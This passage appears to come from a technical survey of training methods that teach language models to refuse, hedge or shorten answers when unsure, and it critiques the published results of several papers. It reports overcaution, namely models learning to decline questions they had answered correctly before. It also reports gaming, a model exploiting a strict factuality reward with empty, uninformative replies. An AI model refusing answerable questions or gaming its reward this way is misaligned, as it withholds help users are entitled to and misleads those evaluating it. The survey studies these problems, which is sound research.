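These figures don't show that CRaFT reduces over-refusal, although the paper presents it as a way to do so. CRaFT gave fewer right answers than the simple labels on both tests. Across two models and four datasets, right answers fell in seven of eight comparisons. CRaFT did better on the paper's combined score, which penalizes errors heavily. For this model on MMLU, one wrong answer cancels about two right ones.

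CRaFT made the refusals more selective. On MMLU, the model trained on simple labels gave about three right answers for every wrong one, so refusing more questions at random would have lost about three right answers for each error avoided. CRaFT reduced right answers by 10.6 points and wrong ones by 12.0 points. That ratio is much better, but users who want the model to answer more of the questions it knows still get fewer right answers.

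A later filter provides better evidence that conflicting labels cause over-refusal. An, Lou and colleagues (*Purging the Gray Zone*, 2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether it would answer a question correctly. Known and unknown questions overlapped near the classifier's dividing line, in what they call a gray zone. They kept only the quarter of the training questions furthest from the line, used the classifier's predictions as labels, and fine-tuned the model with SFT.

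They compared this with labels based on whether the model's answer was right, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on four datasets. One score combined how many known questions the model answered correctly with how many of its attempted answers were right. It improved in seven of the eight comparisons when the classifier read the model's state just before the model answered. On TriviaQA, the score rose from 77.3 to 80.9 for Llama and from 75.8 to 77.7 for Qwen. A matching score for refusals also improved in seven of the eight comparisons. Gains on both scores suggest that the models distinguished known from unknown questions more accurately.

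Using the classifier's labels without removing the gray-zone questions worked less well. On TriviaQA, Llama's overall score was 74.4 with the original labels, 75.7 with the classifier's labels, and 77.1 after also removing the gray zone. Qwen's score fell from 75.0 to 73.3 with the classifier's labels alone, then rose to 77.6 after removing the gray zone.

Both filters handle confident errors poorly, and Xu and colleagues found these errors the hardest to train away. CRaFT keeps the unknown questions that the model answers least consistently, so it tends to drop those where the model repeats the same false answer. An and colleagues' method may label such a question as known and train the model on the correct answer, which can teach it to state a fact it hasn't learned. Training the model to refuse these questions would address the errors directly, but it would also restore some of the conflicting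 labels that the filters remove.

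## Hedged answers against overconfident answers

Even with good filters and a careful mix of pairs, training a model to refuse makes it withhold some correct answers. Developers can instead let the model answer and train only how confident it sounds. A user who asks about the bridge then still gets a year, along with an indication of how far to trust it.

### Two comparisons for one hedge

An answer can be right or wrong, and flat or hedged. Two kinds of pair set a hedged version of an answer against a flat version of the same answer:

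| | Wrong-answer pair | Right-answer pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | "I think it was 1912." | "It was 1907." |
| Rejected | "It was 1912." | "I think it was 1907." |

A builder worried about overconfidence might include only wrong-answer pairs. As with refusals, a model can satisfy such one-sided pairs without any idea of which answers are wrong. Suppose it hedges 10% of its answers before training, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The average DPO loss for three possible results is then as follows:

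| Hedging after training | Wrong-answer pairs only | Equal numbers of both |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of all answers, as before | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 90% of all answers | 0.497 | 0.717 |
| 90% of wrong answers, 10% of right ones | 0.497 | 0.595 |

If the preference data only includes pairs that favor a hedged answer over a confident wrong one, a model does as well by hedging everywhere as by hedging selectively, and hedging everywhere is easier to learn. If the data also includes pairs that favor a confident correct answer over a hedged one, a model that hedges everywhere does worse than it would without this training.

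A real model's internal estimate of how reliable an answer is will be only rough. If a share $p$ of the answers it rates as equally reliable are right, wrong-answer pairs make up $1-p$ of the pairs for that group. The earlier formula for the odds of refusing also applies to hedging, so training multiplies the odds of a hedge by $\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an initial hedging rate of 10%, training raises the rate to 87% for answers that are right 40% of the time and lowers it to 0.2% for answers that are right 60% of the time.

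The model learns to hedge only when its answer is less than 50% likely to be correct, so an unhedged answer may be correct only slightly more than half the time. A builder who wants a hedge on every answer that is less than 80% likely to be correct would have to count each wrong-answer pair four times.

Supervised training can also teach a model to hedge. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) describes a method in which the model always answers and adds a phrase that reflects how likely the answer is to be right. The fine-tuned models' phrases were well calibrated. This method needs a suitable phrase for every training answer, whereas building preference pairs only requires knowing which of two answers is better.

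### LACIE: pairs ordered by a simulated listener

Wording such as "I think" is only one way to sound unsure. A model can also sound sure through its tone, or by adding details that it may have made up. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, therefore used a second model to judge how convincing each response was as a whole. The construction has five steps:

1. A speaker model, Mistral-7B, answers each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions ten times. Its prompt asks for one or two sentences that reflect how confident it is and why.
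2. A follow-up prompt extracts the short answer from each response, and a comparison with the reference answers marks it right or wrong.
3. A script deletes the short answer from the response. Without this step, a listener based on the same model as the speaker accepted most responses.
4. The listener, also Mistral-7B, reads what is left. It has instructions to judge only the phrasing, and it gives a probability of accepting the answer. Responses above 0.66, the median, count as convincing and the rest as doubtful.
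5. Responses to the same question form pairs. Convincing right answers and doubtful wrong answers tie for first place, doubtful right answers come next, and convincing wrong answers come last.

This order produces five kinds of pair. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used 2,757 of each, or 13,785 in all.

| Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Doubtful and wrong | Convincing and wrong |
| Convincing and right | Doubtful and right |
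| Convincing and right | Convincing and wrong |
| Doubtful and right | Convincing and wrong |
| Doubtful and wrong | Doubtful and right |

The top two rows are the wrong-answer and right-answer pairs described above, except that the two responses in a pair can give different answers. The bottom row is odd because its preferred response is wrong and its rejected response is right. This preference follows from the tie for first place and contradicts OpenAI's October 2025 ranking.

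The mix of pairs also favours doubtful responses. In two of the three kinds of pair that set a doubtful response against a convincing one, the doubtful response is the preferred one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues intended this caution because they consider trusting a wrong answer worse than distrusting a right one.

The controls were the same models trained on pairs in which the right answer was preferred to the wrong one, regardless of the listener's judgment. In the results below, confidence is the listener's probability of accepting the answer, and precision is the share of accepted answers that were right. All the models are base models, with no earlier training as assistants.

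| Model | Training pairs | AUROC | ECE | Precision | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 0.54 | 0.15 | 56% | 0.8% |
| | Correctness only | 0.58 | 0.16 | 63% | 8.9% |
| | LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 69% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 0.57 | 0.19 | 55% | 13.2% |
| | Correctness only | 0.63 | 0.24 | 63% | 9.6% |
| | LACIE | 0.72 | 0.12 | 70% | 35.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | None | 0.53 | 0.27 | 58% | 12.9% |
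| | Correctness only | 0.65 | 0.21 | 78% | 12.2% |
| | LACIE | 0.80 | 0.14 | 84% | 32.8% |

Before training, the models sounded about equally sure of their right and wrong answers, so AUROC was close to 0.5. Hedging more on all answers would have left it there. After training, AUROC rose to between 0.72 and 0.80 because the models generally sounded surer of their right answers than their wrong ones. The listener's role in the preference pairs accounts for about 13 points of that rise on average.

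LACIE's advantage over correctness-only pairs was less consistent in models that had already been trained as assistants. For the chat version of Llama-3-8B, AUROC was 0.71 with correctness-only pairs and 0.72 with LACIE, and precision was 70% with both. But the listener accepted 83% of the right answers with LACIE, compared with 56% with correctness-only pairs.

The base models also began to decline a quarter to a third of the questions, although no training response was a refusal. The declined questions were mostly harder ones. Before training, Mistral-7B correctly answered 33% of the questions it later declined and 62% of the others. Even so, about 8% of all test questions were ones it answered correctly before training and declined afterwards. For example, when asked which number-one single came from a Diana Ross album, the original model correctly named "Upside Down", while the LACIE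 model replied that it didn't know her work. The chat versions of Llama 3 declined far fewer questions, 8.5% for the smaller model and 4.6% for the larger.

The simulated listener shares a base model with the speaker, so a test on people matters more than a test on that listener. Five crowd workers saw Mistral-7B's answers to 100 trivia questions, from before and after LACIE training, and accepted or rejected each answer. The analysis excluded questions whose answers the workers already knew.

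| | Before training | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

After LACIE training, readers' trust in the model's wrong answers fell by almost half, while their trust in its right answers barely changed. This is the most direct evidence in this literature that preference pairs can teach a model to hedge when it is wrong, and to do so usefully for readers, although it comes from one small model and a few readers. The training also affected the model's tone. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." for a correct answer stated with 100% confidence.

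There is less evidence on new kinds of question. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers from Mistral-7B rose from 27% to 39% with correctness-only pairs and to 55% with LACIE, while the share of informative answers fell from 99% to 97% and 90%, respectively. Only 10% of the answers with LACIE were uninformative, so refusals can explain at most 10 points of its 28-point gain in truthfulness. But TruthfulQA doesn't measure whether the model hedged on the answers that would have been wrong.

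### LoGU: hedging single claims in long answers

A biography might contain thirty claims, some right and some wrong, so one hedge for the whole text is of little use. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, built pairs in which individual claims carry the doubt:

1. The model being trained writes an answer, such as a biography.
2. GPT-4o splits the answer into claims that each hold one piece of information.
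3. GPT-4o checks every claim against passages from Wikipedia or a web search and marks it as supported or refuted.
4. For the best version, GPT-4o rewrites refuted claims as admissions of doubt and keeps the supported ones. "She was born on August 15, 1974" becomes "I am not sure when she was born."
5. For the worst version, it does the reverse, casting doubt on supported claims and keeping the refuted ones.
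6. GPT-4o joins each set of claims into a fluent text.

The best version ranks above the original answer, which ranks above the worst version, so each question gives three pairs. The pair of best and original works like a wrong-answer pair, and the pair of original and worst works like a right-answer pair. Most of these hedges drop the claim entirely, so they are closer to small refusals inside a longer answer than to "I think it was 1974".

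A cap limits admissions of doubt to about 20% of the claims. If an answer has 16 supported and 10 refuted claims, the best version keeps the 16, turns 4 of the refuted ones into doubts and leaves out the other 6. The worst version keeps all 10 errors, turns 2 of the supported claims into doubts and leaves out the other 14. The pairs therefore also teach the model to omit doubtful claims and to prefer true claims to false ones, and any gain in accuracy comes partly from that.

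Yang and colleagues first used SFT on the best versions, then DPO on the pairs. They tested the result on biographies, LongFact (questions about 38 topics) and WildHallu (subjects that real users had asked chatbots about). They counted a hedge as well placed if the model answered wrongly when asked directly about that fact. The figures are for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

| Test set | Training | Flat claims that were right | Wrong claims per answer | Hedges per answer | Hedges well placed |
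|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | None | 38.8% | 27.9 | – | – |
| | SFT | 54.5% | 11.4 | 3.8 | 77.1% |
| | SFT, then DPO | 65.4% | 6.5 | 6.3 | 80.7% |
| LongFact | None | 86.2% | 4.6 | – | – |
| | SFT | 88.6% | 3.2 | 3.3 | 43.5% |
| | SFT, then DPO | 91.3% | 2.1 | 5.4 | 54.6% |
| WildHallu | None | 71.5% | 8.3 | – | – |
| | SFT | 79.2% | 5.7 | 2.4 | 51.1% |
| | SFT, then DPO | 84.4% | 3.5 | 4.5 | 61.8% |

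DPO made the model's hedges more accurate and also raised their number by between 63% and 85%, although Yang and colleagues describe SFT as the stage that gets the model to express doubt and DPO as the stage that makes the doubt accurate. The figures imply that between 70% and 90% of the hedges DPO added were well placed, a higher rate than SFT achieved on any of the three sets except perhaps the biographies. Because there were more hedges overall, the number of misplaced ones also rose slightly, from about 1.9 to 2.4 per answer on LongFact. The number of correct claims per answer fell from 24.9 to 21.8.

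Even after SFT, the model's hedges matched its errors to some extent. On LongFact, 43.5% of them were well placed, far more than if they had been placed at random, since only about 14% of the original model's claims were wrong. But SFT uses only good examples. The model can learn from these that a biography should contain a few doubts, and that dates are a likely place for them, without being trained on any misplaced doubts. The worst versions in the DPO pairs provide examples of misplaced doubts.

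A test with another model's data supports this explanation. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on data built from Mistral's answers. After SFT, the model placed its hedges about as well on average as it did with Llama's own data. After DPO, the share of well-placed hedges was 2 to 3 points lower on all three sets than with Llama's own data. A model can learn how to phrase a hedge from another model's answers, but where it should hedge depends on what it knows. No experiment removed only the worst versions, so some of DPO's benefit could come from the other pairs or from further training.

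Both stages were also necessary. With DPO alone, Mistral's unhedged claims in the biographies were correct 68.7% of the time, more often than with the full method, but its hedges were less accurate (76.6% well placed). Yang and colleagues report that this model didn't express uncertainty effectively. It may have learned to omit doubtful claims instead of hedging them.

Raising the cap on hedging in the SFT data from 20% to 80% lowered the accuracy of unhedged claims on the biographies from 54.5% to 47.0%, and the share of well-placed hedges from 77.1% to 73.7%. Human readers found answers from the model trained with the 20% cap the most helpful, ahead of the original model's. Answers from the model with a 60% cap were less helpful and less fluent.

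For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO improved the placement of hedges by only 1 to 3 points on the biographies and LongFact, and by 8 on WildHallu. The method did carry over to ASQA, the set of ambiguous questions, which was not used in training. On ASQA, DPO raised the share of well-placed hedges from 63.2% after SFT to 68.9% for Mistral, and from 48.8% to 55.2% for Llama.

These scores don't measure how many unknown facts the model still states without hedging. A model can also score well by expressing doubt only about trivial details. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up benchmark from the same group, addresses both problems. It asks for answers that cover a fixed list of facts, such as a film's director and release date, and pairs every fact with a short question. Ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, expressed doubt about fewer than 10% of the facts they didn't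 know, even when instructed to express uncertainty.

Training helped more than prompting. Models trained on long answers also hedged better on short questions, but training on short questions did not improve long answers. Most honesty data consists of short questions, so it may not improve a model's long answers.

### A score for each of the four outcomes

Preference pairs record which outcome is better, but not by how much. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave each outcome a numerical score and used the scores to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. To hedge, the model could write a fixed marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact, and a search system could then look the fact up.

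The final scores were 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it, and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, leaving the marker out earns $5p - 2(1-p)$ on average, and adding it earns $3.5p$. The marker therefore pays when $p$ is below 4/7, or 57%. An earlier version of the reward had scores of 5, 1, 0 and −1, which put the break-even point at 20%. The change in behaviour follows the arithmetic:

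| Training | Marker pays below | Wrong answers with marker | Right answers with marker | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, instruction only | – | 39% | 8% | 29.7% |
| Early scores | 20% | 61% | 16% | 48.7% |
| Final scores | 57% | 76% | 36% | 46.6% |

With both versions, the marker tracked errors more closely than it did with the instruction. Moving from the early to the final scores mostly made the marker more frequent. It flagged another 15 of every 100 wrong answers, but also another 20 of every 100 right ones. That can be worthwhile if a flag only triggers a search, but it would not be for a person reading the answers. In one published example, the model correctly explains that England won its only World Cup in 1966, then adds the marker and says it isn't clear when England last won.

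The training prompts resembled TriviaQA questions. The marker's value varied widely on other question sets. The rates below are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers with the marker.

| Test set | Wrong answers with marker | Right answers with marker |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72% | 23% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 74% | 17% |
| HotpotQA | 82% | 42% |
| Natural Questions | 67% | 42% |
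| MuSiQue | 95% | 85% |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the marker separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as on TriviaQA. On MuSiQue, which is much harder, the model got only 6.6% of the questions right and marked nearly every answer. It had evidently learned that it usually gets such questions wrong, but the marker no longer helped identify the right answers. The same recipe worked about equally well on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which marked 73% of its wrong answers and 31% of its right ones.

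### Hedges that follow the model's own consistency

LACIE, LoGU and the marker all treat a hedge as correct when the answer is wrong. The definition of honesty in *Position* instead requires a hedge to follow the model's own probabilities, whatever the facts are. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) applies this idea by measuring the gap between how decisively a response states a claim and how confident the model is in it, so both too much and too little hedging count against the model. The models it tested did poorly.

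Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *SAGE*, argue that preference pairs are badly suited to teaching a model how sure to sound. A model that gives an answer in 90% of its samples and a model that gives it in 30% can produce the same pair, although the second should sound much less sure. The objection holds for any single pair but is weaker over a whole dataset, because answers given less consistently end up in wrong-answer pairs more often, and a model can learn from the difference.

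Their alternative computes a target for each question from 20 sampled answers. For every two samples $i$ and $j$, it takes the similarity of the texts, $s_{ij}$, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If the final answers differ, it multiplies the similarity by 0.8. The results form a 20-by-20 table $K$, and the target is a measure of how spread out the table is:

$$t = -\frac{\operatorname{tr}(P \log P)}{\log 20}, \qquad P = \frac{K}{20}.$$

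Here $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a table's diagonal entries and $\log P$ is the matrix logarithm. The target is 0 when all the samples are identical and 1 when no two have anything in common. The penalty for different final answers matters because two texts that end in "52" and "53" score as almost the same on a general measure of similarity.

Training then touches only the statement of uncertainty:

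1. The model writes eight responses to a question, each with an answer and a stated uncertainty.
2. Each response gets a weight, which is larger the closer its stated uncertainty is to the target.
3. The model learns to make the highly weighted statements more likely, given the answers that come before them. The words of the answer itself don't enter the loss.

This design removes the risk, present with ordinary pairs, that the model may change its answers as well as its tone. In the experiments, the stated uncertainty was a number, so they don't test phrases such as "I think".

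The target uncertainty is not the probability that an answer is wrong. If 10 samples say 1907 and 10 say 1912 in otherwise identical sentences, at least half are wrong, yet the target is only 0.11. With twenty different years it would be 0.35, and only differences in wording could raise it further. The scale also depends on the factor of 0.8, which the builder picks. When Shi and colleagues varied this factor from 0 to 1 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the trained model's average stated uncertainty rose from 0.00 to 0.50 on the same questions.

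For a related reason, the headline calibration scores are weak evidence about the model's errors. The published Brier scores and calibration errors evidently measure agreement with the target that the model was trained on, not with correctness. With the factor at 0, the model claimed complete certainty about every answer, and only about 60% of its answers were right. Its Brier score against correctness would have been around 0.4, but the published score was 0.083.

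A fairer test is whether the answers with the lowest stated uncertainty were right more often. On TriviaQA, the most confident half of the answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was 65% right after SAGE training, compared with 44% when a prompt simply asked for the uncertainty and 57% for the best rival method. On MATH-500 the figure was 74%, the same as for ordinary supervised training on confidence. (The paper describes these as answers above a confidence threshold, but the figures only make sense as shares of the answers ranked by confidence.)

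Replacing the target with a count of how many samples disagree with the most common answer gave 54% on TriviaQA, so the more complex target seems to have helped. The reported gap on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, is much larger, at 57% against 24%, but it is hard to believe. If both versions were equally accurate overall, as the paper's description of a shared pool of answers suggests, the least confident fifth of the simpler version's answers would have to be about 90% right.

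SAGE's stated uncertainty thus tended to be higher for wrong answers to factual questions than for right ones, at least in how it ranked answers. Shi and colleagues trained and tested on questions from the same sets, so there is no evidence that this holds for new kinds of questions. They also acknowledge that a model can be stable but wrong, in which case it is trained to sound certain.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, tested new kinds of question and produced hedges in words. They first use reinforcement learning to train the model to follow each sentence with a confidence score that matches how consistently it makes that claim across samples. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then rewrites the answer with hedges that suit the scores, so a developer can change the style without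 retraining.

Unusually, the reward also depends on how well the model predicts what share of its scores will match. When a response has better scores than the others in its group, an accurate prediction strengthens its reward. For example, when three of four scores match, the reward for the scores is multiplied by 2 if the model predicted 75%, and by about 1.4 if it predicted 0%.

Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and tested on ten datasets that included mathematics and science. They scored the results with a refined form of Yona and colleagues' measure, on which 1 means expressed confidence perfectly matches consistency.

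| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B, all ten | Qwen3-8B, PopQA | Qwen3-8B, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| SFT on template hedges | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without the prediction | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning with the prediction | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| The same, rewritten as hedges | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

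Without the prediction, Qwen3-8B learned to match its confidence on PopQA but was worse than the untrained model on average. With the prediction, both models scored at least 0.81 on every dataset. Verbal hedges kept nearly all of this performance, and human judges preferred them to the template hedges about 96% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit. GPT-5 scored 0.61 with a prompt designed for the purpose.

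Hedges that follow consistency this closely warn a reader of errors only if the model is less consistent when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues report a Brier score comparing consistency with correctness, which after training was 0.19 for Qwen3-8B and 0.26 for Llama-3.1-8B. Stating each model's average accuracy as the confidence in every answer would score about 0.25 for Qwen and 0.24 for Llama. Qwen's consistency therefore helps predict its errors. Llama's hedges accurately reflect its consistency, but across these ten datasets that consistency predicted errors slightly worse than a constant would have.

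## Partial answers against full answers

A hedge leaves the doubtful claim in the answer and warns the reader about it. A model can also express doubt by claiming less. Suppose someone asks who designed a bridge, when it opened and how long it is. The model reliably names the designer, Ada Holt, but has only a rough idea of the date and the length. A full answer would be "Ada Holt designed the bridge. It opened in 1912 and is 240 metres long." The model could instead say less in any of these ways:

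| Way of saying less | Answer |
|---|---|
| Leave out the doubtful claims | "Ada Holt designed the bridge." |
| Answer at a coarser level | "Ada Holt designed the bridge. It opened in the early 1900s and is a few hundred metres long." |
| Answer only the known parts | "Ada Holt designed the bridge. I don't know exactly when it opened or how long it is." |

The gaps in the top answer are obvious because the question named each part. If the request had been "Tell me about the bridge", the reader couldn't tell that the model had left anything out. The coarser answer keeps the most information. The bottom answer omits the rough date but shows the reader what to look up elsewhere.

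### Why the more factual answer is often the shorter one

Builders of preference data usually score a long answer by its precision, the share of its claims that are correct, and mark the higher-scoring of two answers as chosen. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and 14 are right, a precision of 70%. The model could add five claims, each 60% likely to be right. On average the reader would gain three correct facts, but precision would fall to 17/25, or 68%. Any claim less likely to be right than the average of the others lowers the expected score, so the answer with the highest expected precision contains only the model's surest claim.

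Rejected answers therefore tend to be longer than chosen ones, so DPO on such pairs can shorten all of a model's answers without teaching it which claims are doubtful.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues combined the length limit described earlier (a difference of about 10% at most) with a margin rule, which ensures that the two answers really differ in factuality. They sampled ten answers to each of about 4,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored them with VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web search results. For each prompt, they took the pair with the largest gap in precision, provided that the gap exceeded 10 percentage points and the pair was within the length limit. About 3,700 prompts had such a pair.

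The table shows averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT on the most factual of ten answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO on the pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |

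The SFT stage, which had no length rule, reduced the model's correct claims by a quarter. DPO on pairs of similar length restored them and raised precision further. This is consistent with the purpose of the length rule, but no run tested DPO without the rule to measure its effect.

The low win rate suggests the rule doesn't preserve everything readers want in an answer. A model can keep its answers long and accurate by filling them with safe facts that have little to do with the question. In early reinforcement learning experiments by the same group, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" said he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

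Even small differences in length may matter. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, describe ACPO, a method that builds preference pairs without a fact-checker. The model answers each question 30 times, and a program groups similar sentences from all the answers. Each sentence adds a point to its answer's score if its group has at least two members and subtracts one if it stands alone. The answer with the highest score becomes the chosen one, and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one.

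Because the score is a total and not a share, it can favour long answers or short ones, depending on how consistent the model is. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, chosen answers averaged 478 in length and rejected ones 457. For the less consistent Phi-3-mini, chosen answers averaged 307 and rejected ones 327. After DPO, Llama made 19% more claims per answer on LongFact than before training, and Phi-3 made 22% fewer. Average length gaps of about 5% therefore accompanied much larger changes in output. A 10% limit on the length gap in each pair would allow gaps of that size, so a builder should also check that the chosen answers aren't consistently the shorter ones.

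The ACPO experiments included a direct test of length. It started from the five best and five worst answers to each question, then replaced one or two of the rejected answers with others selected to narrow the length gap. These are the results on LongFact:

| Model | Rejected answers replaced | Length of chosen and rejected answers | Precision | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 466 and 449 | 79.6% | 150.6 |
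| | 1 | 466 and 461 | 80.2% | 140.2 |
| | 2 | 466 and 468 | 81.4% | 127.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 287 and 295 | 85.1% | 72.5 |
| | 1 | 287 and 285 | 85.4% | 75.6 |
| | 2 | 287 and 279 | 84.9% | 75.2 |

As Llama's chosen answers lost their length advantage, the trained model made fewer claims and its precision rose. Phi-3 instead made a few more claims, with almost the same precision. On biographies, the number of claims changed in the same direction for each model. The paper's conclusion that balancing increases the number of claims therefore holds only for Phi-3. More generally, the trained model's output followed the length gap between the chosen and rejected answers.

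Shortening answers improves their accuracy only if the model leaves out the claims most likely to be wrong. When the preference data always favored Phi-3's shortest answer over a random one, the trained model made 10.6 claims per biography, down from 88.4 before training, but its precision barely changed, from 41.7% to 42.8%. ACPO reached 51.8% precision with 67.1 claims.

### Training on sentences instead of whole answers

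Ordinary DPO may fail to teach a model which claims to omit, partly because it scores each answer as a whole. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its sentences. If a chosen answer has four correct sentences and one false one, the loss pushes up the probability of all five. If the rejected answer has two correct sentences, the loss pushes down their probability along with that of the errors.

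Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, removed these sentences from the calculation. An annotator model called ANAH-v2 labels every sentence in the sampled answers as right or wrong. The answer with the highest share of right sentences becomes the chosen one, and the answer with the lowest share becomes the rejected one. Write $\rho(s)$ for the factor by which training has changed the probability of sentence $s$, given the sentences before it. The loss is then

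$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \sum_{\substack{s \in y_w \\ s \text{ right}}} \log \rho(s) \;-\; \beta \sum_{\substack{s \in y_l \\ s \text{ wrong}}} \log \rho(s)\right)\right].$$

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 questions about other topics. The sentence counts below are totals over the whole test. The last column comes from FactScore, a separate tool that checks smaller claims.

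| Training | Right sentences | Wrong sentences | Share right | Share right, FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5% | 25.6% |

Ordinary DPO improved the model almost entirely by making it write fewer sentences. With the mask, the model made fewer errors and wrote 101 more correct sentences than with ordinary DPO. One would expect this if ordinary DPO had been suppressing correct sentences in the rejected answers. The size of the benefit is less certain, because ANAH-v2 labelled both the training data and the test answers. Measured with FactScore, the mask's advantage is 2 points instead of 9.

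Masking doesn't prevent omission on unfamiliar kinds of question. On biographies, which were not in the training data, the FactScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. Wrong claims per answer fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. An earlier method that used ordinary DPO reached 38.0% and kept 15.9 correct claims per answer. A reader who wants as many true facts as possible might prefer the earlier method's answers.

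Gu and colleagues also varied where the answers in the pairs came from. Training on pairs sampled from another model, InternLM2-7B, gave a score of 59.4%, compared with 77.5% for the model's own answers. In another version, Llama wrote the chosen answers with a reference document in its prompt and the rejected answers without one. The model trained on these pairs scored only 39.4%, worse than before training, even though the document should have improved the chosen answers. It wrote more than twice as many sentences as the original model, and 61% of them were wrong.

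Gu and colleagues attribute this failure to the difference in prompts. A related explanation is that the document supplied facts the model hadn't learned, so the pairs trained it to give detailed answers without giving it the knowledge those answers required. A builder who wants fuller answers therefore can't just add facts to the chosen answers.

### Rewarding only answers without errors

The strictest way to discourage false claims is to give no credit to an answer that contains any. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, using reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. Their system retrieves web documents related to an answer, and a second language model checks whether the answer contradicts them. The answer gets a reward of 1 if the second model finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise.

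This reward strongly favours short answers. If each claim is 90% likely to be right, independently of the others, an answer with five claims has a 59% chance of earning the reward and one with 30 claims has a 4% chance. An answer with no claims always earns it. Only the penalty for drifting from the original model discourages empty answers, because the original model usually gives detailed ones.

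When the researchers set the weight of this penalty to 0.001, the model found the exploit, giving brief, uninformative replies with few errors, and its win rate on AlpacaEval's general prompts fell. Raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this. However, no value is universally safe. The main run with Qwen3-8B also used 0.001, and its AlpacaEval score hardly changed (54.7 before training and 53.9 after). The main runs also stopped if performance on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which would have limited any damage.

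In that main run, nearly all the claims the model stopped making under the strict reward had been false. The average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. In the same study, DPO with a 10% limit on length differences reduced the share of wrong claims in biographies from 76.2% to 66.9%, while the strict reward reduced it to 45.8%.

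### Preferring the more detailed of two correct answers

The opposite approach rewards detail directly. Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) note in *InFact* that a model may say Barack Obama was born in the United States when it could have said Honolulu. Their training data has 3,000 questions, each with correct answers ranked by how informative they are. When a question calls for a list, such as the awards a person won, a longer correct list ranks above a shorter one.

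Training has two stages:

1. The model answers each question. If the answer is correct but not the most detailed, the SFT target is a correct answer one level more detailed. If it is wrong, the target is "I don't know".
2. Answers then earn a score. A correct answer at level $j$, where level 1 is the most detailed, earns $1/\sqrt{j}$. A refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. DPO uses these scores to decide which answer in a pair is better.

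The scores rank a detailed right answer highest, followed by a vague right answer, a refusal, and a wrong answer. Treated as numbers, they justify choosing the most detailed answer over a level-4 answer that is certain to be right only if the detailed one is at least 75% likely to be right. Preference pairs keep only the order of the scores, so how much risk the model learns to take depends on which pairs the builder includes and how often.

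Cohen and colleagues tested the method on five other sets of questions. Precision here is accuracy on attempted questions, and recall is accuracy on all questions. The original Llama-3.1-8B attempted every question, so its precision and recall were equal. The last column is calculated from precision and recall after training.

| Test set | Precision and recall before | Precision after | Recall after | Questions attempted after |
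|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 53.5% | 70.1% | 47.2% | 67% |
| PopQA | 38.5% | 65.5% | 35.9% | 55% |
| TruthfulQA | 34.9% | 59.4% | 26.2% | 44% |
| Natural Questions | 28.9% | 61.7% | 21.5% | 35% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 80.2% | 86.9% | 75.1% | 86% |

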